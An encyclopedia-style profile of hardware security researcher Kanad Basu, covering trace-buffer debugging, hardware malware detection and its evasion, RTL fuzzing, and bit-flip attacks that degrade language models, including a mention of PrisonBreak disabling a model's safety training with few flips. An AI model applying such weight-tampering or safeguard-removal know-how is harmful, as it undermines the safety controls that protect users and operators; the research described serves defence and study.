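# Kanad Basu: hardware security research and work on AI compute governance

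## Career, from Florida to UT Dallas and Rensselaer

Kanad Basu is a computer engineer and an associate professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State. He works on hardware security, the study of attacks on and through computer chips and of defences built into them. Most of his publications deal with faults, malware and tampering, and have little to do with policy. He comes up in debates on AI governance because of one 2025 paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which he wrote with nine co-authors. Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips, so some researchers propose to observe or regulate AI development through the chips, an approach known as compute governance. These proposals need chips that produce accurate reports of their use even when the owner would prefer otherwise, and judging whether such chips can be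 built takes expertise in attacking and defending hardware.

### Chips and how engineers check them

Antivirus programs and most other defences are software, and malware that gains enough control of a machine can disable them. Hardware security moves some of the defence into the chip and also covers attacks on the chip itself. Basu's seminar *Security* (2025) at RPI covered hardware that detects malware, attacks on the chip supply chain, and threats to AI hardware and quantum computers. He argued that hardware is a more robust base for trust than software because changing it requires physical access. That argument holds well against malware that arrives over a network, but it is weaker against the machine's owner, who has physical access and is usually the party under scrutiny in compute governance.

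Much of Basu's work concerns the system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip, such as the one in a phone, that combines a processor, memory interfaces and other blocks. The blocks often come from several suppliers, so the company that assembles the chip may have designed only part of it. Any block can introduce an error or a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious circuit added on purpose. Ordinary tests may miss a Trojan because the chip still does its normal job. RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025) describes a contest built on this problem. Students mentored by Basu used large language models to help plant Trojans in OpenTitan, an open-source design for a root of trust, the component that the rest of a system relies on for basic security functions. The altered design still had to work correctly under the standard tests. The students found four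 exploitable bugs and implemented Trojans, checking the language models' drafts by hand.

Before manufacture, a chip exists only as a description in code and as a network of logic gates. In pre-silicon verification, engineers check that description for errors by simulating it and applying formal methods, which are forms of mathematical proof. They can inspect any signal and fix errors by editing a file. Basu explained in his doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Observability Enhancement Techniques for Post-Silicon Validation and Debug* (2012), that engineers catch the vast majority of functional errors at this stage. The few that escape are expensive to find and fix.

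Post-silicon validation is the search for those remaining errors in a manufactured chip. Engineers run the chip on test inputs and look for wrong behaviour. They are looking for design flaws, which every copy of the chip shares, whereas manufacturing tests check individual copies for physical defects. Engineers also look for electrical faults that are hard to model in advance, such as crosstalk, in which a voltage change on one wire disturbs another wire close to it.

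The main difficulty at this stage is that nobody can watch every wire inside a finished chip. Designers therefore add a trace buffer, a small memory on the chip that records a few selected signals while the chip runs. After a failure, engineers copy its contents and try to work out what went wrong. Designers have to choose the signals before manufacture, and they want to keep the buffer small because it takes up space and adds no function for the customer. Basu cited industrial studies in which post-silicon validation accounted for more than half of an SoC's total design effort, measured in cost, for chips made with 65-nanometre technology. His doctorate was on how to learn what a chip is doing from a handful of signals, and the same difficulty arises in much of his later security research.

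### Degrees and posts

Basu earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and telecommunication engineering from Jadavpur University in Kolkata. His RPI staff page dates the degree to 2007, but he gave 2003 in the biographical sketch at the end of his dissertation. The later date is more likely, because RPI lists a summer internship in India in 2006 and a first patent filing with Florida colleagues in 2007, and 2003 would fit the start of a four-year degree.

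Basu completed his doctorate in computer engineering at the University of Florida in August 2012. His adviser and doctoral committee chair was Prabhat Mishra, who works on designing and checking embedded systems (computers built into other products). The university's web page for Mishra's project *Post-Silicon Validation and Debug* lists Basu as the only graduate student and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Intel as sponsors. Basu interned at Intel twice during his doctorate. One of his mentors there, Priyadarsan Patra, later wrote four papers with him and Mishra.

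According to the *Short Biography of Dr. Kanad Basu* from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, he worked at IBM and Synopsys after his doctorate, but it gives no dates. He was at IBM India in 2013, when he published *Observability-aware Directed Test Generation for Soft Errors and Crosstalk Faults* with Mishra and Patra. RPI lists a staff award from Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, for the last quarter of 2015. Automotive IQ, an events site for the car industry, also lists Intel as an employer after the doctorate, but his dissertation and the IEEE biography mention Intel only for internships. His publication list has nothing between 2013 and 2017, which is common for engineers in industry.

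Basu returned to academic work as an assistant research professor in electrical and computer engineering at New York University (NYU). No exact dates for this post are public, but his papers with NYU researchers begin in 2018. By autumn 2019 he was teaching at the University of Texas at Dallas (UT Dallas) as an assistant professor. He stayed for six academic years and taught courses including digital circuits, computer architecture and hardware security. His last course there ran in spring 2025.

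He joined RPI's Department of Electrical, Computer, and Systems Engineering in autumn 2025, as RPI announced that September in *ECSE Welcomes New Faculty Members!* (2025). He most likely started in mid-August, because the National Science Foundation dates two of his grants at RPI from 15 August 2025. He joined as an associate professor, one rank above his former post at UT Dallas, and the department's staff list, *ECSE Faculty*, still gives that rank. The 2025 governance paper lists UT Dallas as his affiliation because he had not yet moved when a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference, accepted it that June.

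### The TIES lab

At UT Dallas, Basu set up the Trustworthy and Intelligent Embedded Systems (TIES) lab, which he now leads at RPI. It has the same name as the University of Florida lab that hosts Mishra's project. Basu writes on his RPI page that the lab aims to improve the reliability and security of modern hardware, from SoCs to AI hardware and quantum computers. He also lists heterogeneous integration, which means combining separately made pieces of silicon in one package. The department adds functional safety, which means making sure that a circuit fault does not lead to a dangerous failure, for instance in a car.

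The move split the group, and in early 2026 Basu listed five doctoral students at RPI and three at UT Dallas. Of the six others who had already finished, two went to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and the rest to Samsung, the chip maker NXP, Intel Labs and a start-up. These close ties to industry also show in the lab's choice of problems, many of which concern chips for cars.

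Basu's quantum computing papers began to appear in 2022 and apply familiar questions about conventional hardware to quantum computers. With Chao Lu and Christian Pilato, he developed QHLS, a framework that converts high-level descriptions into quantum circuits. Other papers cover equivalence checking, which tests whether two circuits compute the same thing and is a standard step in verifying ordinary chips. He has also worked on side channels, the unintended signals, such as timing, through which a computer leaks information. In a 2025 paper, Navnil Choudhury, Basu and colleagues studied leaks between customers sharing one quantum computer. In another that year, Basu studied timing attacks on quantum cloud services with Aydin Aysu, who is also a co-author of the governance paper.

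### Main collaborators

Basu wrote ten papers with Mishra between 2008 and 2013. The earliest were about compressing test data. Most of the others were about post-silicon validation, mainly how to choose which signals a trace buffer should record. Basu continued this work after he left Florida, publishing on it with Binod Kumar, Masahiro Fujita and Virendra Singh from 2017 to 2020, by which time he had also started working on security.

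Basu turned to security at NYU, where he worked mainly with Ramesh Karri. They co-wrote fourteen papers from 2018 to 2021. Several are about detecting malware from the traces a running program leaves in the processor. Others examine what a saboteur could do through chip-design software. In *COPPTCHA* (2020), Basu, Suha Hussain, Ujjwal Gupta and Karri used hardware-level activity to track compliance with COPPA, the US law on children's privacy online. The governance paper shares the basic idea of checking compliance with a rule by monitoring hardware, but applies it to AI.

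Basu and Karri also worked on post-quantum signatures. A digital signature is a code attached to a message that lets the recipient check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today, so cryptographers have designed replacements, which have to run on real chips without being too slow or taking up too much circuit area. In 2019 Deepraj Soni, Basu, Mohammed Nabeel and Karri presented a hardware evaluation of candidate schemes at a conference of NIST, the US standards agency, which was choosing new standards. The four then wrote Basu's only book, *Hardware Architectures for Post-Quantum Digital Signature Schemes* (Springer, 2020), with Najwa Aaraj and Marc Manzano.

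His research on AI hardware also goes back to NYU. In 2018 Jeff Zhang, Tianyu Gu, Basu and Siddharth Garg published a study of permanent faults in an AI accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. At UT Dallas this became one of the lab's main research subjects, largely through Arnab Raha, an industry engineer who has co-authored more than twenty papers with Basu since 2021. Suvadeep Banerjee and Suriyaprakash Natarajan co-authored many of them. The group first studied accidental faults in accelerators and their memory, and ways to detect and locate them. Later papers also cover faults that an attacker causes on purpose, including bit flips, which change a single stored digit from 0 to 1 or back.

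Shamik Kundu links most of this AI work together. He was one of Basu's first two doctoral students at UT Dallas, from autumn 2019 to spring 2024, with functional safety as his field. He went to Intel Labs and has kept publishing with the group. (Souvik Kundu, another co-author on several of the same papers, is a different person.)

### The CAREER award

In February 2025 Basu won a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for researchers early in a faculty career. The project, "Security-Aware Next Generation Embedded Hardware Design", is about malware on embedded devices and is intended for use in cars, medical equipment and military systems. According to the NSF abstract, conventional antivirus software recognises modern malware poorly and uses too much of a small device's resources. The alternative is to use the hardware to help detect malware. Earlier detectors of this type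 read hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as memory accesses or executed instructions, but they raise too many false alarms.

Basu plans to give the detector more detailed information than these counts. He wants to build features into the chip that supply the sequence of instructions a program executes, along with the kind of register contents engineers use for debugging. Algorithms then use the changes in these data over time to classify the program as harmless or malicious, and are meant to show the basis for each classification. The third part of the project protects the detector itself from attackers, who might disguise malware so that the classifier passes it or spy on the new features. Spying is a serious risk because the features expose what a program is doing. The project also pays for teaching, including hardware design camps for high-school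 students and an educational game about malware.

Basu's *CAREER* grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) runs at RPI from 15 August 2025 to 28 February 2030. The estimated total is $545,801, of which the NSF had committed $347,792 by June 2026. Basu won the award while he was in Dallas, so these figures probably describe it after its transfer to RPI and may leave out money already spent in Texas. His other NSF grant at RPI, estimated at $290,443 and ending in September 2026, funds a joint project on information flow. The project studies how to show that secret data inside an SoC cannot reach parts of the chip where they do not belong, even when something interrupts the chip's normal operation.

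## Research on monitoring chips and finding design flaws

### Choosing which signals to record

A trace buffer might record 32 signals in a circuit that has well over a thousand. Logic gates connect the recorded signals to the rest, so an engineer who has the design can work out many of the missing values. Basu's doctoral work was about choosing the few signals that reveal most of the others.

An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, shows how the inference works. Forward inference goes from inputs to output, so if either input is 0, the output must be 0. Backward inference goes from output to inputs. If the output is 1, both inputs were 1. If the output is 0, at least one input was 0, but the engineer needs more information to tell which. For instance, if one input is known to have been 1, the other must have been 0. Flip-flops, one-bit memory cells that take a new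 value at each tick of the chip's clock, sit between the gates, so the engineer can also use a recorded value to infer what another signal was a tick earlier or will be a tick later.

The usual measure of success is the restoration ratio, which is the total number of recorded and inferred states divided by the number of recorded states. A state is the value of one signal in one clock cycle. If the buffer records two signals for four cycles, it holds 8 states. If the engineer can infer 12 more, the ratio is (8 + 12) / 8 = 2.5.

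In *Efficient Trace Signal Selection for Post Silicon Validation and Debug* (2011), Basu and Mishra looked for signals to record that together completely determine others. Earlier methods scored each signal by adding up the chances of inferring every other signal from it, then recorded the signals with the highest scores. Basu and Mishra argued that certainty about some signals is worth more than a fair chance of inferring many.

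Their method takes the circuit and the buffer size as input. It treats the circuit as a network in which the flip-flops are points and the paths through gates are links. Each link's value is the probability that the flip-flop at one end determines the one at the other. For example, suppose a link passes through a single AND gate whose inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The flip-flop holds 0 with probability 0.5, which forces the output to 0. The flip-flop and the second input are both 1 with probability 0.25, which also settles the output, so the link has a value of 0.75. A second AND gate on the same path lowers the value to 0.625.

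The program adds up the weights of each flip-flop's links and selects the flip-flop with the highest total. It then forms a region from that flip-flop and its neighbours, doubles the weight of links inside the region, and selects the next flip-flop from there. The region grows with each choice until the buffer is full. The extra weight favours signals that complete information the engineer already has in part.

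Basu and Mishra illustrated this with a circuit of eight flip-flops, A to H, and room to record two of them for five cycles. Both their method and the earlier ones choose C first. The earlier methods then add F, which gives 26 known states from 10 recorded ones, a ratio of 2.6. The new method adds A instead and gets 32 known states, a ratio of 3.2. The gain comes partly from B. A and B feed C through an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, so whenever A is 0, B equals the next value of C.

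On the three largest circuits in a standard benchmark set, Basu and Mishra's method had an average restoration ratio 151% higher than one earlier method and 113% higher than another, using realistic inputs that keep the circuit from resetting itself. With fully random inputs, the average gain over the first of these methods was 41%. Signal selection also took up to 90% less time. Basu and Mishra reported a smaller average gain, 11%, over a third method, which uses the chip's external inputs as well as the recorded signals. One of their ratios is given as 1.61 but should be 1.16 based on the underlying numbers, and correcting it lowers that average gain to about 8%.

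The ratio can also be misleading about the value of a bigger buffer. In one benchmark circuit with 1,426 flip-flops, recording 8 signals gave a ratio of 78, so the engineer knew the values of about 624 flip-flops in an average cycle. Recording 32 signals took four times the storage but raised that number only to about 640, a ratio of 20.

Selecting signals gate by gate is slow in a large design. *RATS* (Basu and Mishra, 2013), the journal version, added a way to select them at register-transfer level (RTL). RTL is the code in which engineers describe a chip's registers and the operations between them, before software turns it into gates. On five open-source designs, this ran 500 to 3,600 times faster than gate-level selection and needed 3 to 191 times less memory. It restored about as many states, but sometimes slightly fewer because it has to record whole registers even when some of their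 bits reveal little.

Later work tried to fix weaknesses in this approach. Rahmani and Mishra, in *Feature-based Signal Selection for Post-silicon Debug using Machine Learning*, wrote that methods which analyse a circuit's structure are fast but restore poorly, while methods that simulate the circuit restore more but require a lot of computation. *RATS* is a structural method. *A Post-Silicon Trace Analysis Approach for System-on-Chip Protocol Debug* (2020) adds that gate-level methods judged by the restoration ratio are hard to scale to large SoCs, and instead selects signals by the messages that a chip's blocks exchange. The ratio counts every state equally, including many irrelevant to the failure under investigation. Inference also relies on each gate behaving as designed. This holds for a design error, because the chip faithfully reproduces the flawed design, but an electrical fault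 can make an inferred value wrong.

### Detecting malware from hardware signals

Trace buffers usually stay in the chip after validation ends. *PREEMPT* (Basu, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2019) reuses them to detect malware. The buffer records internal activity while a program runs, and machine-learning classifiers use the record to label the program malicious or benign. Because the buffer is already in the chip, the method adds no circuitry for collecting data and does not slow the processor. PREEMPT caught 94% of malware and raised a false alarm on 2% of benign programs.

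Most programs on a normal device are harmless, so even a 2% false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If one program in a thousand is malicious, a detector with these rates raises about 20 false alarms for each piece of malware it catches. It could still be useful for triggering a closer check, but it would be a poor basis for deleting programs automatically.

Hardware performance counters are a more common source of data than trace buffers, because ordinary software tools can read them. A processor may count hundreds of kinds of event, but typically only four to six at once. A detector's designer therefore has to choose which events to count and how often to read the totals.

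In *A Theoretical Study of Hardware Performance Counters-Based Malware Detection*, Basu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) presented a framework for analysing the probability of detecting malware, given a program, a set of counters and a sampling rate. The detector reads the counters at fixed intervals and compares the readings with a reference from a clean run. The sampling rate matters because a short burst of malicious code barely changes a total that covers a long interval. The choice of counters matters because code that triggers none of the counted events doesn't change the readings. The approach suits devices that run the same few programs for years, since somebody has to record the clean run first.

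The main objection to counters is that their readings are too noisy to distinguish malware from harmless programs reliably. Zhou and Gupta (2018) tested six types of classifier and scored them by F1, a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Neural networks at first scored 78.75%, but their score fell to 35.66% when the researchers repeated the test 1,000 times with different divisions of the data into training and test sets. Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, scored 80.22% in the repeated tests. Zhou and Gupta also hid ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++, and the detector missed it.

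Part of this criticism was about how researchers ran their experiments. In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), Zhou, Gupta and colleagues wrote that many researchers had since avoided the shortcomings their group had pointed out. The Notepad++ result is harder to dismiss, because an attacker can deliberately look for such hiding places.

Dinakarrao and colleagues showed in 2019 that attackers can also run harmless code alongside malware to shift the counts until a classifier mistakes the malware for a normal program. Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu responded with a moving target defence in *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They trained several classifiers on different sets of counters. The detector picks one at random for each reading, so an attacker cannot know which counts to disguise.

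They trained the defence on 300 malicious and 300 benign programs, then tested it on 50 new pieces of malware. They ran this test on a physical computer, a small ARM-based Raspberry Pi 3, because counters behave differently inside a virtual machine. They also tested 15 new pieces of malware on an x86 processor, the type found in most PCs. The table gives the share of malware that the detector recognised.

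| Processor and classifier | Without evasion | With evasion | With evasion and the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM, decision tree | 74.2% | 54.0% | 72.4% |
| ARM, neural network | 72.1% | 51.0% | 73.2% |
| x86, decision tree | 82.3% | 45.1% | 70.8% |
| x86, neural network | 84.3% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

The defence recovered nearly all of the detection performance lost to evasion on the ARM processor, and about two-thirds of it on x86. Even before evasion, though, roughly one alarm in four on the ARM machine was false, in a test where half of the programs were malware. On a normal computer, where malware is much rarer, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Basu's CAREER project addresses this problem.

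Kuruvila and colleagues also calculated that an attacker would have about a 1 in 10<sup>1864</sup> chance of guessing the detector's configuration. With 20 counters and at most four per classifier, there are 6,195 possible classifiers, and a designer can combine any two or more of them, which gives about 2<sup>6195</sup> possible detectors. But the detectors in the main tests used only two classifiers, and there are only about 19 million possible pairs. An attacker who can try programs against the detector also does not have to guess blindly.

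Adding classifiers makes guessing harder for an attacker but worsens detection, because the best counters are already in use. With five classifiers, the neural-network version recognised 65.5% of disguised malware, down from 76.0% with two. The experiments also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. A stronger version of the attack only produced more of the same misleading events, and the detector still caught about 76 to 78% of the malware. The results therefore support the defence against an attacker who targets a fixed set of counters, but do not show how well it would work against one who tries to disguise all of them.

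### Searching designs for security flaws

A detector of this kind relies on the security of the chip it runs on. Basu's group also looks for security flaws in the chip's RTL code before the chip is manufactured. This is difficult because there are so many situations to check. For example, if a block unlocks its debugging functions only when a 32-bit input equals one particular value, a random test has about one chance in four billion of finding that value.

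Symbolic execution avoids guessing by treating the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, and collecting the conditions that lead to each branch of the code. A program called a solver then finds an input that meets those conditions and reaches the branch. The weakness is path explosion, where the code has too many paths for the tool to solve them all. Thirty two-way branches in a row make about a billion paths.

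Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") uses both kinds of input together. The tool runs the design on an ordinary input and records the conditions along the path the design takes. It then reverses one of those conditions, solves for an input that meets the changed set of conditions, and runs the design again. In the example, the first run takes the "not equal" branch, and the solver supplies the unlocking value for the second. Each run follows a path the design can take, and the tool solves for only one new path at a time.

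Xingyu Meng, Shamik Kundu, Arun Kanuparthi and Basu applied the technique to hardware security in *RTL-ConTest* (2021), which searches RTL code for vulnerabilities. *Countering the Path Explosion Problem in the Symbolic Execution of Hardware Designs* (2023) lists it among the tools that demonstrated the power of symbolic methods on hardware, but says they all still struggle with path explosion.

One answer is to use the solver less by combining it with fuzzing, which runs a design on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Fuzzing is fast, but it tends to get stuck in the parts of a design that are easy to reach. *SymbFuzz* (Miftah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that fuzzes a design and calls the solver when it stops finding new behaviour. Basu is the last of the paper's five authors.

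SymbFuzz takes the RTL code and a list of security properties, which are rules the design must never break. For example, data on the chip's shared bus must never equal part of a secret key. Before the search starts, the tool maps the states the design's control registers can take and the transitions between them. For a toy circuit with one eight-value register and one two-value register, the map has 8 × 2 = 16 states. A state with three or more transitions out of it becomes a checkpoint.

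The fuzzer then runs in intervals of 300 clock cycles and records the states and moves it has covered. When several intervals pass without progress, the tool goes back to the nearest checkpoint with unexplored exits by replaying the inputs that led there. The solver finds inputs that will open a new exit, and fuzzing resumes from there. For each broken rule, the engineer gets the time of the violation and the inputs that caused it. The tool runs inside the Universal Verification Methodology, the chip industry's standard framework for test environments, so a company could add it to an existing process.

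The main test used a version of OpenTitan from HACK@DAC'24, a competition in which contestants hunt for security bugs in a deliberately flawed chip. SymbFuzz found 17 flaws. In one, the power manager started the chip without checking that its permanent memory was intact. In another, the encryption block exposed parts of its key on the bus. One flaw was also in the original OpenTitan, where a block for passing messages gives no warning when something repeatedly tries to write to reserved addresses. The chip discards the data correctly, so the harm is limited, but an attacker could keep trying unnoticed. Miftah and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types, includes it as a new entry.

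The researchers ran three other fuzzers on the same design and published details of the 14 flaws that at least one of those fuzzers missed. RFuzz missed 12 of the 14, HWFP missed 8 and DifuzzRTL missed 6. In the abstract, the researchers call these "14 new bugs", but at least one of the other fuzzers also found most of them. All three missed four of the flaws according to the flaw-by-flaw comparison, or six according to the conclusion.

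SymbFuzz also covered more of the design than the other fuzzers after 9.1 million inputs, by about 6% over DifuzzRTL, 10% over HWFP and 15% over RFuzz. Miftah and colleagues report a 6.8-fold speed-up over unguided random testing, but the advantage looks smaller when counted in inputs. Random testing levelled off after about 2.7 million inputs, and SymbFuzz and the other fuzzers reached the same coverage with 1.2 million.

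SymbFuzz also found all 11 flaws that earlier fuzzers had reported in three other open-source processors, CVA6, Rocket-Chip and Mor1kx. The code for those fuzzers is not public, so the researchers could not run them on OpenTitan for a direct comparison.

Some of SymbFuzz's success comes from the properties it checks rather than its search. Many fuzzers compare a chip's output with a reference model's and report any difference. This works badly for the leaked key, because the flawed design and the reference give the same output. A property that forbids putting key material on the bus catches the leak at once. Running the other fuzzers with the same properties would show how much the solver and the checkpoints add, but Miftah and colleagues did not report such a test.

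Relying on properties is also the tool's main limitation, because it cannot report a flaw that breaks none of its rules. Miftah and colleagues based their rules on public catalogues of known weaknesses and adapted them to each design. Some are very specific. One requires a particular bit in the random number generator's checking logic to match a particular signal, which it fails to do in the flawed version. Engineers with an unfamiliar design would not know in advance that they needed that rule. Other researchers have tried to automate rule writing. *Isadora* (2021), for example, generates properties about how information flows through a design.

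## Research on faults and attacks in AI hardware

A chip with a flawless design can still give wrong results because of a manufacturing defect, wear, or an attacker who alters its memory. Basu and his co-authors have studied these problems mainly in AI accelerators, where one wrong value can affect many later calculations.

### How an accelerator computes a layer

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. With inputs a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>N</sub>, the layer's first output is

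y<sub>1</sub> = w<sub>11</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>12</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>1N</sub>a<sub>N</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>

where the w's are weights and b<sub>1</sub> is a constant. The other outputs use the same inputs with their own weights. A simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0, then turns these outputs into the next layer's inputs.

Many accelerators do this arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small units. The chip first loads one weight into each unit, then moves the inputs across the rows. Each unit multiplies its input by its weight, adds the product to a running total and passes the total to the unit below. The total at the bottom of each column is one output. Suppose a column of three units holds the weights 2, −1 and 3, and the inputs are 4, 5 and 1. The first unit passes down 8, the second subtracts 5 and passes down 3, and the third adds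 3 to give 6. The next column receives the same inputs one clock cycle later. Reusing each input in every column saves energy, because the chip reads it from memory only once.

The same arrangement spreads errors. If a defect in the second unit leaves the bit worth 64 stuck at 1, the unit passes down 67 instead of 3, and the column's result is 70 instead of 6. The fault also affects more than one weight, because a layer too big for the grid is processed in blocks. In a grid of 256 by 256 units, each unit handles about 61 weights from a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, and a permanent fault disturbs those calculations every time the network runs.

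### The 2018 fault study

In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), Zhang, Gu and colleagues measured the damage on a simulated grid of that size, modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit. They injected stuck-at faults, in which a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever its inputs are. They put faults only in the arithmetic circuits, leaving out the memory, which error-correcting codes can protect, and the control logic, which takes up very little of the chip.

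Four faulty units out of 65,536 cut the accuracy of a speech recognition network from 74.13% to 39.69%. The faults often affected high-order bits, so the errors were large. Engineers therefore cannot count on neural networks to tolerate permanent faults, although earlier work had suggested that the networks tolerate hardware errors well enough for engineers to ignore them.

The remedy uses the tests that manufacturers already run on each chip to locate the faulty units. A bypass circuit then lets the running total skip them. This has the same effect as setting every weight assigned to those units to zero, and networks can often lose many weights with little harm. Loading a zero into a faulty unit would not work, because its output would still be wrong. The bypass adds about 9% to the circuit area. An optional second step retrains the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

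With a quarter of the units faulty, the bypass alone preserved nearly all the accuracy of the speech network and one that reads handwritten digits. When half were faulty, both networks also needed retraining to restore near-normal accuracy. AlexNet, a larger image recognition network, still lost 8% in accuracy after retraining.

Every chip has its own pattern of faults, so the manufacturer would have to retrain the network for each one. Retraining AlexNet took up to an hour, or 12 minutes with fewer rounds of training and slightly lower accuracy. AlexNet is tiny by current standards, and retraining a large language model for every chip would be impractical. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) presents a way to keep using the faulty unit and account for its behaviour in the calculation, without changing the hardware.

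Basu's later papers listed by RPI include a 2022 study of memory faults in accelerators and a 2024 study of deliberate bit flips in binary neural networks, which store weights as single bits.

### Why one bit can matter

The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit flips. In 8-bit two's complement, a common format for whole numbers, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A neural network weight of 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, but flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The network then uses −123 in every calculation with that weight until someone reloads the model.

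A bit flip can cause a larger error in a floating-point weight, because some of the bits set the number's scale. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a 16-bit weight that changes from 0.5 to 32,768 after one flip. 8-bit weights stay within a fixed range, so models that use them are usually harder to damage.

Most bit flips do no noticeable harm. *Invisible Hands* (2025) reports that corrupting bits at random does not disrupt a large language model. The concern is an attacker who knows which bits matter and can flip them. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows, even if the program does not have permission to write to those rows.

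### AttentionBreaker

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) examines whether large language models have a few critical bits, and whether anyone could find them with a realistic amount of computing. Researchers already knew that a few well-chosen bit flips could ruin an image classifier, but many expected large language models to be safer because of their many weights and redundancy. Basu is the last of the paper's seven authors.

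Older search methods recalculate how sensitive the model is to its weights after every flip, which takes too much time and memory for a large model. AttentionBreaker instead uses an evolutionary search, which improves a pool of candidate solutions over many rounds. Later papers often call the attack GenBFA, after this search and the preprint *GenBFA* (Das, 2024).

The main result concerns LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, stored in 8-bit form. Changing three bits out of roughly 64 billion cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by a factor of 100,000 on Wikipedia text.

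An attacker could use such a collapse to disable a service, but users would quickly notice that the answers were nonsense.

### Fewer flips and subtler damage

In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues reduced the number of flips to as few as one. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU and on classifying sentences as positive or negative. One flip pushed accuracy below chance in every test on 16-bit models. One flip was also enough in 11 of the 14 tests where they could alter only 8-bit weights, and the other three took three to seven. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in AttentionBreaker, fell from 69% to 0% on MMLU after one flip in its 8-bit weights.

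These figures are the best of three runs, each scored on 100 questions, so they show what a successful search can achieve. The search found 52 bits in the 16-bit Llama model that could each push its MMLU score below chance, but only two among the 8-bit weights. Storing weights in 8 bits seems to reduce the problem without removing it. Results also depend on which bits the attacker can change. An earlier study that flipped only the sign bits of 16- and 32-bit weights found no obvious loss of performance.

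In *TFL* (2026), the same three researchers, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, then used fewer than 50 bit flips to make models give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, with little effect on answers to unrelated questions. In their example, a model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president. They also cite PrisonBreak, an attack that disables a model's safety training with fewer than 25 flips. Such damage could go unnoticed for much longer than the collapse AttentionBreaker causes.

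### How realistic the attacks are

AttentionBreaker, SBFA and many similar studies flip bits in software and assume that an attacker can flip exactly the bit their search selects. SBFA and TFL also assume full access to the model's weights, which is a mild assumption for open models because anyone can download them. Flipping the chosen bit in a real machine is harder, because Rowhammer works only on some memory cells, and each of those flips in only one direction. The attacker also has to get the right data into the right cell.

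Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, studied bit flips in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. When many requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM processes those instructions once and keeps the result in a shared block of graphics memory. A bit flip in that block can affect every request that reads it. The researchers injected flips in software and found that many answers changed, but the harm depended on the task. About 2% of the changes made a correct answer wrong on programming problems, compared with 59% on trivia questions.

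Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a fix. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown how to place a bit flip in a long-lived shared block. The attack also requires GDDR6 graphics memory, a stranger running programs on the same processor, and error correction that is off or fails to catch the flip.

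The maintainers' judgement was about shared blocks, and the evidence for attacks on model weights is stronger. Other researchers have used Rowhammer on real hardware to degrade neural networks, to plant a hidden trigger with one bit flip, and to jailbreak language models stored in graphics memory. But no one has shown Rowhammer bit flips on processors with high-bandwidth memory, the type of memory used in the chips that train the largest models. With error correction on, one tested graphics card produced 94 detectable errors for every silent one.

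According to Guo and colleagues, attackers got around both error correction and a dedicated Rowhammer defence in DDR4, an older type of computer memory. The first attack on its successor, DDR5, worked on only one of ten modules, but a later one flipped bits reliably. AttentionBreaker is therefore good evidence that language models have critical bits, but much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is in a well-run data centre. Outsiders attacking through software also face different obstacles from an owner who can tamper with the chip itself.

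### Defences

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two, but three can escape detection. Some cloud providers leave error correction off because it takes up memory and slows the machine.

Another option is a checksum, a short code that software computes from a block of data when storing it and recomputes before each use to detect changes. Yamamoto and Matsuura's version caught all 120 flips they injected into shared blocks, with no false alarms and almost no loss of speed. Weights also stay fixed while a model runs, so checksums could protect them too, though there is far more data to check. Monitoring the model's answers is less useful against subtle flips, because the wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes.

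Das and colleagues report that AttentionBreaker gets past existing defences for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that many earlier defences focus on image classifiers or on attacks without a specific target. A search for critical bits can also help a defender decide what to protect, and RPI lists a 2025 paper by Sanjay Das and Basu on protecting only those bits. This should require fewer resources than protecting every bit, but any critical bits the search misses are left unprotected.

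In *ModelStar*, Basu and three co-authors (Zubair, Johnson et al., 2026) tried to prove that a network will still give the right answer when its weights change. An engineer chooses an input, such as an image, and an interval within which each weight may vary. ModelStar then computes a set that contains every output the network could produce. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in that set, the classification stays correct for all the permitted weights, including combinations that nobody has tested.

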